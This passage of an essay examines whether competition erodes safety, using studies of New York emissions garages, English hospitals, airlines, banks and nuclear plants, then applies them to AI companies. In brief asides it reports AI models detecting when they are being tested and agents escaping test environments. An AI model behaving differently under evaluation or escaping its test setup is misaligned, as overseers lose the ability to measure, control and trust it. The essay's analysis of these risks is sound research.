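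The paper also tests whether the condition is realistic. One prompt to a language model stood in for a human judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, and up to 100 rephrasings of that prompt stood in for imperfect AI providers. The best weighted mix of these providers matched the "human" much better than the best single provider did. Tests using film ratings and opinion polls gave similar results. These results make the condition more plausible, but they don't show that real companies compete as the paper's model assumes.

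*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the argument to many users who want different things. If a similar condition holds and companies can tailor their models to individual users, each user can get the benefit of a fully aligned model. A developer can't do this with published weights, because everyone downloads the same model.

No weighting can remove a bias that all the providers share. For instance, if every AI company earns more when users spend longer talking to its chatbot, competition between them won't correct the resulting bias. A more serious limitation is that the result protects only users, some of whom are criminals.

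### Garages that pass dirty cars

Drivers usually want their cars to pass an emissions test even when the cars pollute. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests conducted between 2007 and 2010 at 11,423 facilities in New York State, most of them private garages. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't win customers by charging less, but they could by passing cars that should have failed. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and a garage that lost a driver could also lose years of repair work.

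Bennett and colleagues found that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for neighbourhood and the car's mileage, make, model and age. Since only 7% of cars failed, each competitor turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

Several details suggest that competition was the cause, rather than some other difference between garages in crowded areas and those elsewhere. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when they had neighbours. New garages, which were desperate for customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones. Extra competitors also made almost no difference for cars built in 2001 or later, for which the rules made a common trick harder.

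AI companies face similar pressure when customers ask for looser filters. The proposal for competing private verifiers of AI safety is an even closer parallel, because a verifier whose clients can go elsewhere is in much the same position as a New York garage. Bennett and colleagues' result for newer cars suggests that a hard-to-fake test would help, but AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

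*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows mathematically that even markets with many small competing firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. An engineer might have that reaction to building a weapon and refuse to help, but feel little about cutting a week from a safety test.

### English hospitals under two pricing rules

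In the 1990s, hospitals in England's National Health Service competed for contracts from public purchasers and could negotiate prices. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in 2008 that hospitals facing more competition had higher death rates among heart attack patients but shorter waiting times. Purchasers could easily see prices and waiting lists, but knew much less about the quality of care.

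From 2006, the government let patients choose where to have planned treatment and paid hospitals a fixed price for it. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found in 2013 that, after this change, death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition. Heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital, so these studies use the death rate among those patients as a sign of how well the whole hospital is run. Critics doubted that patient choice over planned operations could explain fewer heart attack deaths.

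Fixed prices can't be the whole explanation, because New York also fixed the price of emissions tests. When firms can't compete on price, they compete harder on whatever else attracts customers, which for patients was good care and for drivers was a passing result.

### Airlines and banks with less to lose

Companies may also neglect safety because they are short of money. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year. Using the previous year's margins avoids counting losses that an accident caused as a reason for the accident. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with an average record in the 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

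This estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. But when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, the estimated effect was larger and more precise, so differences in management between airlines probably don't explain it. The effect seemed strongest at small airlines, and there was no clear effect at large ones. Rose suggests that large airlines may have had easier access to money or faced tighter supervision.

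The study measures airlines' profits rather than how many rivals they had. Rose found no increase in accident risk after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978. Competition can reduce an airline's profits, but on this evidence it didn't make flying measurably more dangerous overall.

A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, however, found that airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. This may be because managers close to a target economise on safety to reach it, perhaps without noticing.

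In banking, a company with valuable future profits has more reason to avoid collapse. Suppose a bank can make a safe loan that earns 2, or a risky one that earns 10 but has a 30% chance of bankrupting the bank. If its future profits are worth *V*, the two choices are worth

safe loan: 2 + *V*

risky loan: 0.7 × (10 + *V*)

The risky loan is better for the owners if *V* is below about 16.7. If new competitors reduce *V* from 20 to 10, the bank switches to the risky loan. Deposit insurance makes this easier, because depositors whose money is safe have no reason to demand higher interest from a reckless bank.

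Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested this explanation for the growing number of American bank failures in the 1980s. According to Keeley's 1988 working paper of the same title, the data covered 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that as competition made the right to run a bank less valuable, banks took more risk and held less capital to absorb losses. Later tests of the link between future profits and risk-taking gave mixed results.

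### Nuclear plants that had to earn their keep

Starting in the late 1990s, many American states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that operating performance rose by 10%, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to achieve this.

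Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that stayed with regulated utilities. Safety improved after the sales. In an LSE blog summary, Hausman (2014) lists fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers, but notes that the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

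*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) disputes the size of the improvement. Correcting the data and methods made the estimated effect on emergency shutdowns much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. The most cautious interpretation is that competition did no measurable harm, which is still surprising given the fears at the time.

The likely reason is that accidents cost the new owners money. Nuclear power is cheap to produce once a plant is built, so every day offline is expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $30 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour loses $720,000 a day when it shuts down. A regulated utility that could pass its costs on to customers would have lost less.

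Hausman warns that the data can't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that limited liability means an owner wouldn't pay for all the damage. Hausman also warns that the incentive depends heavily on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that it may disappear when a plant is about to close anyway.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

| Case | Prices | Who bore most of the harm | Safety under more competition |
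|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Fixed | People who breathed the air | Worse |
| Hospitals in the 1990s | Negotiated | Patients | Worse |
| Hospitals after 2006 | Fixed | Patients | Better |
| Banks | Increasingly free | The deposit insurer | Worse |
| Airlines after 1978 | Free | Passengers | No measurable change |
| Nuclear plants | Set by the market | Owners in an outage, the public in a disaster | No worse, perhaps better |

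AI companies set their own prices, and their customers can't easily see how well they guard against rare disasters. English hospitals were in a similar position in the 1990s, when competition improved the aspects of care that purchasers could see but worsened others that they couldn't. Better information could help, as long as customers care about the harm in question. Requiring AI companies to charge fixed prices probably wouldn't help, because they would then have even more reason to compete by loosening filters.

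Who suffers from a failure matters at least as much. Misuse of an AI model resembles the emissions case, since the customer gets what they want and other people are harmed. A fault that takes a model offline is more like a reactor shutdown, because the developer immediately loses sales. But many dangerous failures, such as the Hugging Face attack, don't stop a developer from selling its existing models.

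Thin profits are harder to compare because OpenAI's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 124 percentage points below Anthropic's, while Rose's estimate concerns differences of less than eight. Investors have also been willing to cover OpenAI's losses, so those losses don't mean it can't afford safety work. Anthropic's recent share sale creates a different pressure, because the company now has to answer to public shareholders each quarter. If it behaves like the airlines in the later study, the risk may be higher in quarters when it is close to its target.

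In principle, the banking argument implies that OpenAI should be cautious, because investors value it at close to $1.4 trillion, almost all of it for profits it hasn't yet made. A catastrophe could destroy that value, but so could falling behind, which was much less of a danger for a bank that turned down a risky loan. The prospect of large future profits therefore makes an AI company more careful only if it can be careful without falling behind.

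The United States has no AI regulator with powers like those of its nuclear regulator. The Commerce Department had to use export controls to force Anthropic's models offline, and no regulator could shut down every copy of an open-weight model. Inspectors also need a reliable test. New York revoked or suspended the inspection licences of 175 garages in 2010, but competition still made garages more lenient with older cars.

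None of these industries was racing to build something much more powerful than its existing product. A reactor owner gains nothing from being the first to produce the next day's electricity, and skipping an inspection doesn't make an airline permanently dominant. The industry studies are therefore better evidence about everyday competition over costs and customers than about first-mover advantage. The evidence on first-mover advantage is mostly theory and the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, which had no comparison group without a rival.

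The other industries also had failures that researchers could count. The airlines in Rose's study averaged 1.3 accidents a year each, which was barely enough to detect an effect after three decades. A frontier company releases a few major models a year, and a catastrophe might happen only once. Researchers could instead count smaller incidents, such as agents escaping from test environments, but only if companies reported them consistently. Rose faced the same reporting problem with near misses, because a careful airline may report more of them than a careless one.
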